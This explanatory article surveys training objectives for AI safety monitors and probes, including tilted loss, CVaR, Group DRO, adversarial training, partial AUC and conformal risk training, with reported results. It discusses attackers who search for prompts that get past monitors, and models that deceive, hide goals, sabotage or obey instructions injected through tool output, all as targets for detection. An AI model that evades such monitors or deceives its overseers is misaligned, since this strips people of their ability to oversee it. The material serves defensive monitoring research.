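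They also argue mathematically that tilting produces shorter descriptions, which they take to be more interpretable. Their example has 900 common cases and 100 rare ones, and supposes that tilting raises the probability of a direction being active from 10% to 12% in common cases and lowers it from 50% to 10% in rare ones. They calculate a saving of 25.2 bits per direction. But they put the increase in entropy for each common case at 0.031 bits, when it should be 0.060. With the correct figure, the descriptions become about 1.2 bits longer. The experiment with Claude therefore supports their claim about interpretability better than this argument does.

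Tilting takes more computation than averaging, and Muhamed and colleagues warn of numerical instability and slower convergence at high tilts. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't store exp(10⁹ × loss) for typical losses, so a program has to subtract the largest loss in the batch from every loss first. Nearly all the other weights then round to zero, so a batch of 4,096 tokens may train the dictionary on only one token.

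The tilted dictionaries also worked well only within a narrow range of sparsity. When the dictionary's reconstructions replaced the model's activations, the model predicted text about as well with tilting as with average loss, but only with 85 to 100 active directions per token on physics text and 100 to 140 on toxic text. Outside those ranges, errors grew or many directions stopped being active. Adjusting the sparsity penalty during training reduced this problem.

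### Selected data and the 12.5-point gain

The summary of *Decoding Dark Matter* also reports a gain of 12.5 percentage points in worst-group accuracy. That gain came from selecting data, and the dictionaries involved were trained with average loss.

The test used a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely on gender. On a balanced test set, its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession was 24.4%. The researchers then used dictionaries to find and remove the directions most responsible for this reliance. They compared a general dictionary with one trained further on 8 million tokens of text that had been retrieved using only five biographies as examples.

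| Worst-group accuracy | General dictionary | With selected data |
|---|---|---|
| Full dictionary | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full dictionary, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| One-eighth of the directions | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| One-eighth of the directions, classifier retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

Retraining the classifier after removing the directions reduced the gain from 12.5 points to 0.5. Selection helped much more when the researchers kept only an eighth of the directions, which suggests it matters most when a dictionary has too few directions for the relevant concepts. Some of the gain may also have come from the extra training, which the general dictionary didn't get.

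The physics test avoids that problem because its baseline also received further training. Training on selected data still gave better reconstructions than training on the full collection at the same sparsity. Tilting at best matched average loss on this measure, but it had advantages in coverage and ease of description. The team didn't test tilting without selection on Gemma, so the results don't show what effect tilting has there alone.

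If a developer keeps only 1% of a corpus, including all the text about a certain concept, that concept becomes 100 times as common and has 100 times the influence on the average loss. Selection works even if missing the concept causes only a small error, as with deceit in the earlier example. It requires the developer to know which topic to look for, whereas tilting doesn't, but tilting gives the extra weight to whatever the dictionary reconstructs worst. When a developer can name the danger and find a few examples, the evidence for selecting data is much stronger than the evidence for tilting.

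### Other ways to reach rare concepts

No later study seems to have trained a dictionary on tilted loss, CVaR or any other loss that emphasizes badly reconstructed tokens. Despite its title, *Mind the Tail* (2026) trains its dictionaries on a "Matryoshka" loss, which measures the error in several reconstructions of each activation, made from increasingly large sets of directions. It uses the dictionaries to select data.

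A common addition to the training loss, described in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), makes better use of inactive directions by training them to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. Like tail loss, this focuses on what the dictionary misses, but it doesn't give extra weight to the worst tokens. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reweight the loss on the individual numbers within each activation. Numbers that mix many concepts get less weight, however well the dictionary reconstructs the token.

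Vafaii and colleagues changed the optimizer instead. Their method adjusts each concept's update for how often the concept appears, so that under idealized conditions it learns rare and common concepts at the same rate. In a test on artificial data with 16,384 known concepts, it detected the rarest quarter better than all the standard dictionaries they tried. The method also infers the concepts' strengths differently, through repeated calculations for each token. This takes more computation and may account for part of the gain.

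This change to the optimizer speeds up learning without changing which dictionary has the lowest loss. The artificial test provided one direction for every concept. If the three concepts in the earlier example had only one direction between them, giving it to the common topic would still produce the lowest average loss.

### How well dictionary directions detect concepts

A dictionary may have a direction for a concept and still detect it poorly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on ordinary activations with probes on the strengths of up to 128 dictionary directions. They picked the directions whose average strength differed most between the two classes. For each of 113 classification tasks, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary kinds of probe, then chose again with dictionary-based probes added. The dictionary-based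 probes scored best on validation data for 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test performance.

Dictionary-based probes also brought no average benefit when there were very few training examples, when one class made up as little as 5% of the data, or when up to half of the training labels were corrupted. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, ordinary logistic regression generally did better. One dictionary direction recognized the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Tilting encourages broader directions, which might have covered both languages, but the study did not include tilted dictionaries.

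*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examines how reliably a direction responds to texts similar to those that already activate it. Directions in larger dictionaries were less reliable on average, even after the researchers adjusted for how often each was active. A dictionary large enough to represent a rare danger might therefore miss more occurrences of it.

A developer also has to decide how strongly a direction must respond before it counts as a detection. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) flagged a text or image if any of its tokens scored high enough for a concept. For most of the linear concept detectors they tested, the best threshold was one that only the top 5–10% of tokens belonging to the concept exceeded. Lower thresholds let in too much noise. The method raised F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by up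 to 14 points over alternatives such as averaging the scores.

The tail in that study consists of the strongest activations, not the largest losses. When a dictionary direction responds strongly, the dictionary usually matches part of the token's activation well, so the token is less likely to be among the worst reconstructed. The result therefore supports strict detection thresholds but doesn't support tilted training. Strict thresholds also matter less for dictionaries. When Goldberg and colleagues tested directions from sparse autoencoders, detection was about equally good at every tail share, probably because training had already removed most weak responses.

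## The case for minimizing worst-case loss

The CVaR of the worst tenth covers any shift in which no example becomes more than ten times as common. An attacker doesn't have to stay within that limit. Someone who finds one prompt that gets past a monitor can send it every time, and the monitor's average loss on attacks then equals its loss on that prompt. This is the main reason to minimize the maximum instead. The full argument has four premises:

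1. An attacker chooses the inputs and looks for ones that the monitor misses.
2. The frequency of an attack in the training data is therefore a poor guide to its frequency in use.
3. A single miss may do irreversible harm.
4. The set over which training takes the maximum includes the attacks that will occur.

### How far the premises hold

The first premise fits people who misuse a chatbot and can try again after each failure. It fits a model's own misbehaviour less well, since a model that cuts corners on an unusual task isn't necessarily looking for gaps in the monitor. It doesn't fit harmless users, because hardly anyone writes ordinary messages to set off a false alarm. The premise therefore supports taking the maximum loss over harmful examples and the average loss over harmless ones. This combination is still a coherent risk measure, with fixed weights on the harmless examples and free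 weights on the harmful ones.

The second premise depends on what attackers know. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of a common attack and 60% of a rare one, and the rare one makes up 1% of recorded attacks. If attackers keep to the recorded mix, 1.6% of attacks get through. If they all know about the weak spot and exploit it, 60% get through. If only one attacker in ten does, 7.4% get through, and most of those come from the informed tenth. The rare attack should therefore get far more than 1% of the weight even when few attackers know about it, though not necessarily all the weight.

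The third premise is a weaker reason to minimize the maximum loss than it seems. If a monitor misses each of n independent attacks with probability p, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 attacks, this is 63% when p is 0.1% and 9.5% when p is 0.01%. Irreversible harm is a reason to make p very small, but p is the average miss rate over the attacks that occur, and a developer can reduce it by lowering the alarm threshold or weighting misses more heavily in the loss. The worst case matters more than the average only because attackers can choose which attack to use.

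### Choosing the set

The fourth premise depends on the developer's choice of set. Researchers call it the uncertainty set, and there are four common choices.

| Maximum over | What it covers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Each recorded attack | One ambiguous example can determine the result |
| Predefined groups | Any mix of the known kinds | The developer must know the kinds and label them |
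| Perturbations | Small changes to known inputs | An attacker can make large changes |
| All possible inputs | Anything an attacker could send | Nobody can compute it, so developers have to search |

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) warns that minimizing worst-case loss over a very general set of data distributions can produce overly pessimistic models, which do worse on likely data because they are optimized for implausible data.

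The maximum over single examples is the easiest to compute but often the least useful. Suppose an account's owner and a thief send the same request for help getting into the account, and the developer labels the owner's request harmless and the thief's harmful. A probe that sees only the request must give both the same score. The larger of the two losses is lowest at a score of 0.50, so no such probe can have a maximum loss below 0.69. A useless probe that scores every text 0.50 reaches this minimum. So does a probe that scores these two requests 0.50 and classifies everything else almost perfectly, even though the second probe's average loss is much lower.

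Averaging within groups reduces this problem. In a group of 500 texts, the two requests have only 0.4% of the weight, so training can still improve the group's loss by classifying the other 498 correctly.

Perturbations work best for images, where a small change to the pixels rarely changes what the picture shows. In text, changing one word can make a harmless request harmful, and an attacker isn't limited to small changes and can rewrite the whole prompt.

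### One update of Group DRO

To minimize the highest group average, Group DRO could simply work on the worst group at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier method of this kind unstable in some settings. Their algorithm adjusts the weights gradually. In a version that draws examples from every group, training works as follows:

1. Give all groups equal weight.
2. Compute each group's average loss on the current batch.
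3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a step size.
4. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Adjust the monitor's parameters to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses, and return to step 2.

Suppose the groups are plain text, code and text in cipher, each with both harmful and harmless examples. The table shows one update with a step size of 1. Its last three columns show a variant that subtracts the lowest loss each group could reach.

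| Group | Loss | exp(loss) | New weight | Lowest possible loss | Excess loss | New weight from excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.20 | 1.22 | 28% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 31% |
| Code | 0.30 | 1.35 | 31% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 38% |
| Cipher | 0.60 | 1.82 | 41% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 31% |

After one update, cipher has 41% of the weight. If the losses stayed the same, it would have 94% after ten updates. Normally its loss falls as training concentrates on it, and the weight then moves towards whichever group now has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues report that the algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

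In this example, the extra weight on cipher is mostly wasted, because its loss can fall only from 0.60 to 0.55. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in medicine in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, where a group of patients may have a high loss because their tests contain little information. Their method minimizes the worst excess loss, a version of regret for groups. In our example, this objective would give code the most weight, because code has the most room for improvement.

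The lowest possible loss is hard to estimate for small groups. Konti and colleagues set their estimates low to allow for uncertainty, which reduced the figure for one hospital with 123 patients from 0.237 to 0.027. When they gave each hospital in that data set different features, their method had a higher worst-group excess loss than every rival. It had the lowest worst-group excess loss, 0.278, in a survey of US adults, which they divided so that the groups' lowest possible losses differed more. The best rival designed for patients with different tests had 0.299.

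Subtracting the lowest possible loss doesn't help if a group contains only attacks. A monitor that always answers "harmful" has zero loss on such a group, so the lowest possible loss is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. The earlier example of exploit code and claims of authorization has this problem if its four kinds of text are the groups, because each kind has a single label. A linear probe also can't separate the attacks from the harmless kinds, so the lowest worst-group loss it can reach is 0.69, which requires a score of 0.50 for every kind. Group DRO would therefore produce a useless probe, with or without the subtraction.

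### Why Group DRO needs strong regularization

Like other ways of reweighting examples, Group DRO usually has little effect once a classifier fits all its training data. Sagawa and colleagues showed this on three tasks in which a shortcut works for most examples. In the first, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared in front of water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. In the second, it had to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of which showed blond men. In the third, it had to judge whether one sentence contradicted another, and contradictions often contained words such as "never".

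The table shows test accuracy on the worst group. "Strong penalty" means a penalty on large weights at least a thousand times the usual one.

| Task and training | Average loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Birds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Birds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Hair, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
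| Hair, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentences, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Sentences, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

On the two image tasks, regularization helps models trained with Group DRO and hurts models trained on average loss. Regularization keeps the network from fitting every training example, and the resulting errors fall in the small groups under average loss but not under Group DRO.

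A simpler method, drawing examples from every group equally often, achieved much of this gain on images. When the team tuned each method separately, it gave 88.0% on birds and 83.3% on hair, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO. On sentences, it gave 64.8%, slightly worse than training on average loss, while Group DRO gave 77.7%. But Group DRO reduced average accuracy, from 97.0% to 93.5% on birds and by one or two points on the other tasks.

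For a linear probe trained on cross-entropy, the difference between Group DRO and fixed weights is smaller. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, as it is here, the Group DRO solution also minimizes the average loss under some fixed weighting of the data. Group DRO is then a way to find such weights, whereas the tenfold weight on the rare attack in an earlier section was an assumption.

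### Searching for failures and retraining

Group DRO covers only the groups a developer thought of. Adversarial training tries to cover the rest by searching for inputs the monitor gets wrong, adding them to the training data and retraining. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a deliberately simple task at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured.

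The search had three rounds. First, contractors wrote stories that contained an injury but got a score below 0.05 from the classifier. Next, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these stories, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. The team retrained the classifier after each round. They kept the training set at 166,210 examples for each comparison, so any improvement came from the choice of examples.

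After the three rounds, contractors with the tool took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The remaining failures also seemed somewhat less severe, although researchers using the tool could still produce stories with direct injuries.

The improvement didn't show up on an ordinary test set. Among 2,447 injurious continuations in a random sample, the original and final classifiers each missed two. Both used a threshold near 0.002, which blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations. This barely reduced the quality of the stories, because the language model could write another continuation whenever the classifier blocked one. Blocking a quarter of users' harmless requests would be a much bigger problem.

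Ziegler and colleagues used an ordinary classifier loss rather than the maximum loss, and included injurious examples at up to five times their normal frequency. They addressed the worst case by searching for failures that random sampling would rarely have found and adding them to the training data. This avoids the problem of the single ambiguous example, but protection depends on how well the search covers what attackers will try. The PRBench results for image classifiers also favour searching over random sampling.

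### Results under distribution shift

Early tests found little evidence that robust objectives beat average loss on new kinds of data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark in which image classifiers are trained on several domains, such as photographs and sketches, and then tested on a new one. No method beat average loss by a significant margin. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) gives the benchmark's average accuracy over six of its data sets as 70.9% for average loss and 70.1% for Group DRO. In *ERM++* (2023), an improved version of average-loss training with more careful tuning beat all the recent methods.

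These results are consistent with the gains on birds and hair, where the worst test group was one of the training groups and the uncertainty set therefore included it. A new domain may not resemble any mix of the old ones, so minimizing the loss on the hardest known domain may not help.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested known groups with much less data. In eight of their nine settings, the rarest groups had only eight training images and two validation images each. Given the true group labels, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy in eight of the nine settings, with gains from about one point to more than 40. Part of the improvement may come from model selection, because the researchers used group labels to select the Group DRO model but not the original one.

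Without the true labels, Group DRO was much less reliable. Delzer and Bender tried to infer the groups by clustering explanations of the classifier's decisions, and got usable labels in only five settings. On one set of cancer images, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.6% with true labels and 38.6% with inferred ones, below the uncorrected model's 42.1%. On a set of face images, it rose from 4.8% with true labels to 40.8% with inferred ones. They attribute such reversals mainly to validation groups so small that chance largely determined which model looked best. A developer with only a handful of examples of a rare attack would face the same problem.

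The most consistent method in their study was a form of search and retraining called counterfactual knowledge distillation. It alters each image until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with the original label. This method had higher worst-group accuracy than Group DRO in six settings and tied with it in one. It needs a reliable teacher but no group labels. In the experiments, the teacher was a second classifier trained on balanced data.

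Results for text classifiers are less favourable to Group DRO. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the training texts came from two sources, with positive labels about four times as common in one as in the other. The test data reversed this relationship. Across three data sets, worst-group accuracy averaged 57% for both average loss and Group DRO. Making every combination of source and label equally common gave 64% when done by repeating examples and 65% when done by discarding them. Zhai is similarly sceptical, concluding that reweighting usually doesn't work as expected under distribution shift.

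Part of the disagreement between studies may come from how they define groups. Suppose 80% of texts from one source and 20% of texts from another are harmful, and a monitor learns only to recognize the source, scoring texts 0.80 or 0.20 accordingly. Its average loss is 0.50 on each source, compared with 0.69 for a monitor that scores every text 0.50. If the groups are the two sources, Group DRO favors this shortcut over the constant score. If the groups are the four combinations of source and label, Group DRO favors the constant score, because the shortcut has a loss of 1.61 on harmless texts from the first source and harmful texts from the second. Sagawa and colleagues defined their groups in the second way.

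### One deception probe or several

A monitor has to handle different kinds of deception as well as rare attacks. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that no single probe caught every kind of deception well. They trained linear probes on a language model's activations while it stated simple facts after being told to be either honest or deceptive. Each probe used a different pair of instructions, some of which described a specific kind of deception, such as evasion or concealment. The team then tested the probes on ten other data sets.

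| Probe | Mean AUROC on the ten data sets |
|---|---|
| General instruction to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best specialized probe for each data set, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is too optimistic, because the team chose each probe using the same data on which they measured it. But noise doesn't fully explain the differences between probes. When the team split each data set in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. In a separate test on 16 artificial data sets, each with a known kind of deception, the matching probe beat the general one on 12.

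The study doesn't show whether a worst-group objective would work better or worse than several probes, because each probe learned from one pair of instructions and none was trained on several kinds of deception together, with either average loss or Group DRO. Probes trained on part of a test data set reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of the ten cases. The activations therefore contain the information needed to detect deception, and representative training data mattered more than the choice of instruction.

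Group DRO could help answer the open question of whether one linear probe can use all of that information. A developer could pool the ten data sets, treat each as a group and train on more examples than the probe could memorize. Because the objective is convex, a high worst-group loss after training would reflect the limits of a single linear probe rather than a failure of the optimizer. A low worst-group loss would mean that one probe is enough.

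If it were high, specialized probes would be the better choice. In the exploit-code example, one linear probe can flag code without a claim of authorization, and another can flag a claim without code. Together they flag both attacks and neither kind of harmless text, which no single linear probe can do, whatever its training objective. The drawback is that false alarms add up. Four probes that each flag a different 1% of harmless texts flag 4% between them. Some kinds of deception could share a probe, though, since the 16 specialized probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained fell into four clusters with similar scores.

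### A quantile across domains

A developer who finds the maximum too strict and the average too lax can minimize a quantile of the groups' losses. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to classifiers that will face new domains. The quantile is a VaR computed over the average loss of each domain instead of the loss on each example.

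With ten equally weighted domains, Group DRO minimizes the largest loss, while a 90% quantile objective minimizes the second largest. If one domain is so ambiguous that its loss can't fall below 0.69, Group DRO gains nothing from improving the other nine once their losses are below that level. The quantile objective excludes the ambiguous domain, so training continues to reduce the largest of the other nine losses. If new domains come from the same population as the old ones, about nine in ten should have a loss no higher than the quantile, though ten domains give only a rough estimate.

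The same feature makes the quantile unsuitable against an attacker, and like any VaR it isn't convex. The CVaR of the domain losses, which Williamson and Menon proposed for subgroups, avoids both problems, but it includes any hopeless domain in the tail it averages. A quantile therefore suits unplanned changes, such as customers writing in a new language, but a domain that an attacker can choose needs an objective that counts it.

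## What each objective costs in false alarms

Suppose a company handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor catches 80% of the harmful ones at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor then raises 80 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 7.4% of its alarms are true. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise that share to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 44%. A second stage, like the one in Constitutional Classifiers++, can dismiss many false alarms, but it has to process them first. When harmful exchanges are this rare, most of the work of reviewing alarms comes from the few harmless exchanges with the highest scores, and training objectives treat those exchanges very differently.

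### Whose tail?

A CVaR over all examples pools missed attacks with false alarms. An attack with a score of 0.1 and a harmless exchange with a score of 0.9 both have a loss of 2.30, so they get the same weight in training. The mix of examples in the data determines which kind of error dominates the tail.

If a developer trains on the million exchanges as they are, the worst 5% contains 50,000 losses, and at most 100 of them come from attacks. Attacks then have at most 0.2% of the weight, so CVaR mostly trains the monitor to lower the scores of harmless text, even if the developer chose it to catch rare attacks. On a balanced set of 10,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless exchanges, the worst 5% contains 1,000 losses. If 900 of those come from attacks, attacks have 90% of the weight. But balancing the set also gives missing 1% of attacks the same weight as raising false alarms on 1% of harmless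 exchanges. In the company's real traffic, those rates mean one missed attack and 9,999 false alarms.

Separate tails let the developer state the tradeoff directly:

a × CVaR of the losses on attacks + b × CVaR of the losses on harmless exchanges.

Each class has its own tail size and weight. The harmless tail should be about as large as the false positive rate the developer can tolerate, because the exchanges in that tail determine where the threshold goes. The more that attackers search for weak spots, the smaller the attack tail should be, for the reasons given in the previous section. The weighted sum is still a coherent risk measure when the weights a and b add up to 1.

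*Class-Weighted Classification* (Xu, Dan and colleagues, 2020) applies CVaR to the average loss of each class instead of the loss on each example. Its "label CVaR" limits how far training can increase each class's natural weight. With a 5% tail the limit is a factor of 20, so the 100 attacks in a million exchanges would again have at most 0.2% of the weight. A second version sets a separate limit for each class. With the settings mainly used in the paper, any class can receive all the weight, which makes this version Group DRO with the classes as groups. Compared with ordinary training on a data set with seven classes, this second version reduced the average loss on the worst class from 0.511 to 0.491 but raised the overall average from 0.328 to 0.398.

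A monitor usually has two classes, and minimizing the larger of their average losses tends to make the two losses equal. Equal error rates don't suit most monitors. If both rates were 5%, the company would miss 5 of its 100 attacks and raise about 50,000 false alarms.

### What AUROC hides

Researchers often report how well a monitor ranks inputs without choosing a threshold. For example, *Telling FIBS* reports AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% on two benchmarks as its headline results for sabotage detection. Two monitors with an AUROC of 98.7% can catch very different shares of attacks at the same false positive rate. Suppose one such monitor scores 1.3% of harmless exchanges above every attack and the rest below every attack. At a false positive rate of 1%, it catches no attacks. Suppose the other scores 1.3% of attacks below every harmless exchange and the rest above every harmless exchange. It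 can catch 98.7% of attacks with no false alarms.

The paper also gives one operating point for a different task, in which models denied having a hidden goal. A probe caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%, which would mean 30,000 false alarms on a million harmless exchanges.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured the gap between ranking and detection on four tasks: recognizing high-stakes conversations, predicting whether a language model would refuse a request, predicting whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, and predicting failures by an agent using a web browser. Gao set each threshold on separate data so that, with 95% confidence, the false positive rate would be at most 5% or 10%.

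| Task | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |
| Hidden instructions | 0.922 | 0% | 10.5% |
| Browser failures | 0.874 | no valid threshold | no valid threshold |

The first two rows show monitors that combine activations with the text, and the other rows show monitors that use activations alone. For hidden instructions, the AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection rates count cases of up to ten attempts each, which partly explains the contrast between them. Another activation monitor for the same task had a lower AUROC, 0.803, but caught 53% of cases at the nominal 10% limit.

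Some of the weak detection comes from cautious thresholds. On high-stakes conversations, Gao had only 69 harmless cases for setting the threshold, so the threshold for a 5% limit produced false alarms on only 0.7% of harmless test cases. A less cautious threshold would have caught more. Caution explains little of the refusal monitor's weak detection. When Gao dropped the confidence requirement, the activation probe's detection at the 5% limit rose only from 71.9% to 74.8%.

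### Partial AUC

Partial AUC measures ranking only at false positive rates that a developer could accept. AUROC is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless exchange. Partial AUC up to a 1% false positive rate makes the same comparison using only the highest-scoring 1% of harmless exchanges. Of the two made-up monitors with an AUROC of 98.7%, one has a partial AUC of zero and the other has 98.7% of the maximum.

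Counting correctly ordered pairs gives no useful gradient, so training needs a substitute loss. A common choice for each pair is log(1 + exp(−lead)), where the lead is the attack's logit minus the harmless exchange's logit. *When AUC meets DRO* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with this loss, CVaR selects exactly the pairs needed for partial AUC.

Take one attack with a logit of 2 and four harmless exchanges with logits of 3, 1, 0 and −1. The pairwise losses are 1.31, 0.31, 0.13 and 0.05. Since the loss grows as the harmless score rises, the worst quarter of the losses always belongs to the highest-scoring quarter of harmless exchanges. The CVaR of the worst quarter, 1.31, is therefore the attack's loss against the exchanges most likely to cause false alarms. The full objective is

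the mean over attacks i of [CVaR over harmless exchanges j of ℓ(sᵢ − sⱼ)],

where s is a logit and ℓ is the pairwise loss. The size of the tail is the highest false positive rate of interest. This gives the harmless tail a practical meaning that a pooled CVaR lacks. Replacing CVaR with tilted loss gives an approximation that runs from full AUROC, when t is near zero, to a comparison with the single highest-scoring harmless exchange, when t is very large.

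Zhu and colleagues also consider two-way partial AUC, which adds a minimum detection rate. Its objective also takes a tail over attacks, so training concentrates on the hardest attacks and the harmless exchanges that look most suspicious. It is the ranking counterpart of the two separate CVaRs.

Small batches cause the same problem here as in ordinary CVaR, because a batch of 64 will often contain none of the top 1% of harmless exchanges. The algorithm therefore uses the same kind of running cutoff, but keeps a separate one for each attack.

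This method achieved a higher partial AUC than cross-entropy on three image datasets with few positive cases. The table shows partial AUC up to a false positive rate of 30%, as a share of the maximum.

| Images | Cross-entropy | Tilted version | CVaR version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.845 | 0.869 | 0.877 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.734 | 0.747 | 0.755 |
| Skin cancer | 0.765 | 0.778 | 0.809 |

The gain on skin cancer is the largest but also the least certain, with a standard deviation of 0.025 for the CVaR version. A false positive rate of 30% is far too high for most monitors. At a rate of 0.1%, only ten of 10,000 harmless exchanges would be in the tail, so the objective would depend on very few examples.

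Gao's experiment is more relevant to monitors. On the refusal task, training on partial AUC up to a 10% false positive rate reduced AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the 10% limit, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and the actual false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer who chose monitors by AUROC would have rejected the one that worked better at that limit. However, a version trained for a 5% limit reduced detection at that limit from 71.9% to 57.4%, and Gao tried both versions after seeing the test results. Partial AUC measures performance at the false positive rates that matter for a monitor, but there is still little evidence that training on it helps.

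The substitute loss can destroy a useful ranking, much as CVaR did in the section on average loss. In that section's example, suspicious texts are more often harmful than ordinary ones, but 16% of harmless texts are suspicious. With a false positive limit of 10%, the harmless tail consists entirely of suspicious texts whenever they score higher than ordinary ones. Suspicious attacks can only tie with the texts in that tail, and ordinary attacks fall further below them as the gap between suspicious and ordinary scores grows. Training reduces the loss by closing this gap, which leaves suspicious and ordinary texts with the same score. In this example, training preserves the ranking only if the objective covers false positive rates above 26%.

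### Training under an error limit

A developer can also set a limit on one kind of error and minimize the other. Developers usually train the monitor first and choose the threshold afterwards. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, this is optimal if the monitor ranks inputs by their likelihood ratio. Otherwise, a strict limit on one kind of error can greatly increase the other.

Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, show this for a network that marks the outlines of growths in images of the colon. They limited the share of diseased pixels that the network missed. Given N labelled images that played no part in training, they chose the highest threshold at which

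(1 + the sum of the N images' miss rates) / (N + 1)

was no greater than the limit. The extra 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next image. If the next image comes from the same population as the others, its expected miss rate is then within the limit. When they set the threshold after training and limited misses to 1%, the false positive rate reached as much as 80%.

Their alternative, conformal risk training, brings the threshold into the training step:

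1. Split the batch into two halves.
2. Use one half to find the highest threshold that meets the limit on misses.
3. Measure false positives at that threshold on the other half.
4. Adjust the network to reduce them, taking into account how each adjustment moves the threshold.

The last step is easy because the threshold equals the score of one diseased pixel and moves with it. Training can therefore reduce false positives either by lowering the scores of healthy pixels or by raising the score of that diseased pixel, which raises the threshold. After training, the developer sets the final threshold on fresh data. The method kept misses within the chosen limit and reduced the false positive rate by 23% to 42% on average, depending on that limit. Fine-tuning the network on cross-entropy before setting the threshold did not avoid the high false positive rates.

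Under this formula, a 1% limit on missed attacks requires at least 99 labelled attacks, because the result is (1 + 0)/(N + 1) even if the monitor catches all N of them. A limit on false alarms is easier to support because harmless exchanges are plentiful, but a 0.1% limit requires at least 999 of them, and during training half a batch must contain that many. Batches that large are practical for probes small enough to train on the whole data set at once, as Kramár and colleagues did.

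The method also works with a limit on CVaR. In a simulation of a battery that buys and sells electricity, training under a limit on the CVaR of financial losses improved the average result by 7% to 23% compared with applying the limit afterwards. But if a monitor is simply right or wrong about each exchange, a CVaR limit is equivalent to a limit on the error rate, because the CVaR of the worst 5% is the error rate divided by 5%, up to a maximum of 1. Limiting it to 0.2, for example, is the same as limiting the error rate to 1%. A CVaR limit differs from an error-rate limit only when errors come in degrees, such as the share of harmful passages missed in each session.

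The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones. That is reasonable for ordinary users over a short period, but not for attackers who change their methods once the monitor is in place. A limit on false alarms is therefore easier to trust than a limit on misses.

### Pooling the tokens of a long prompt

False alarms can also come from how a probe combines its token scores. Kramár and colleagues tested this on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts and chose all the thresholds on short prompts.

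| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| 20 heads, highest token score for each | 0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling windows (selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

If a monitor averages its scores over a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a request of 900 tokens gets only 0.1% of the weight, so even very high scores on it hardly change the average. If the monitor uses the maximum score instead, longer prompts cause more false alarms, because every extra token is another chance to cross the threshold. Even if each harmless token independently had only a 1 in 520,000 chance of crossing it, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off an alarm 82% of the time. The probe with 20 heads adds up 20 such maximums,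 one from each head, and each head scores tokens differently.

The selected probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest average. A single odd token affects this score less than it would affect a maximum over individual tokens, and the rest of the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts gave similar results but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones.

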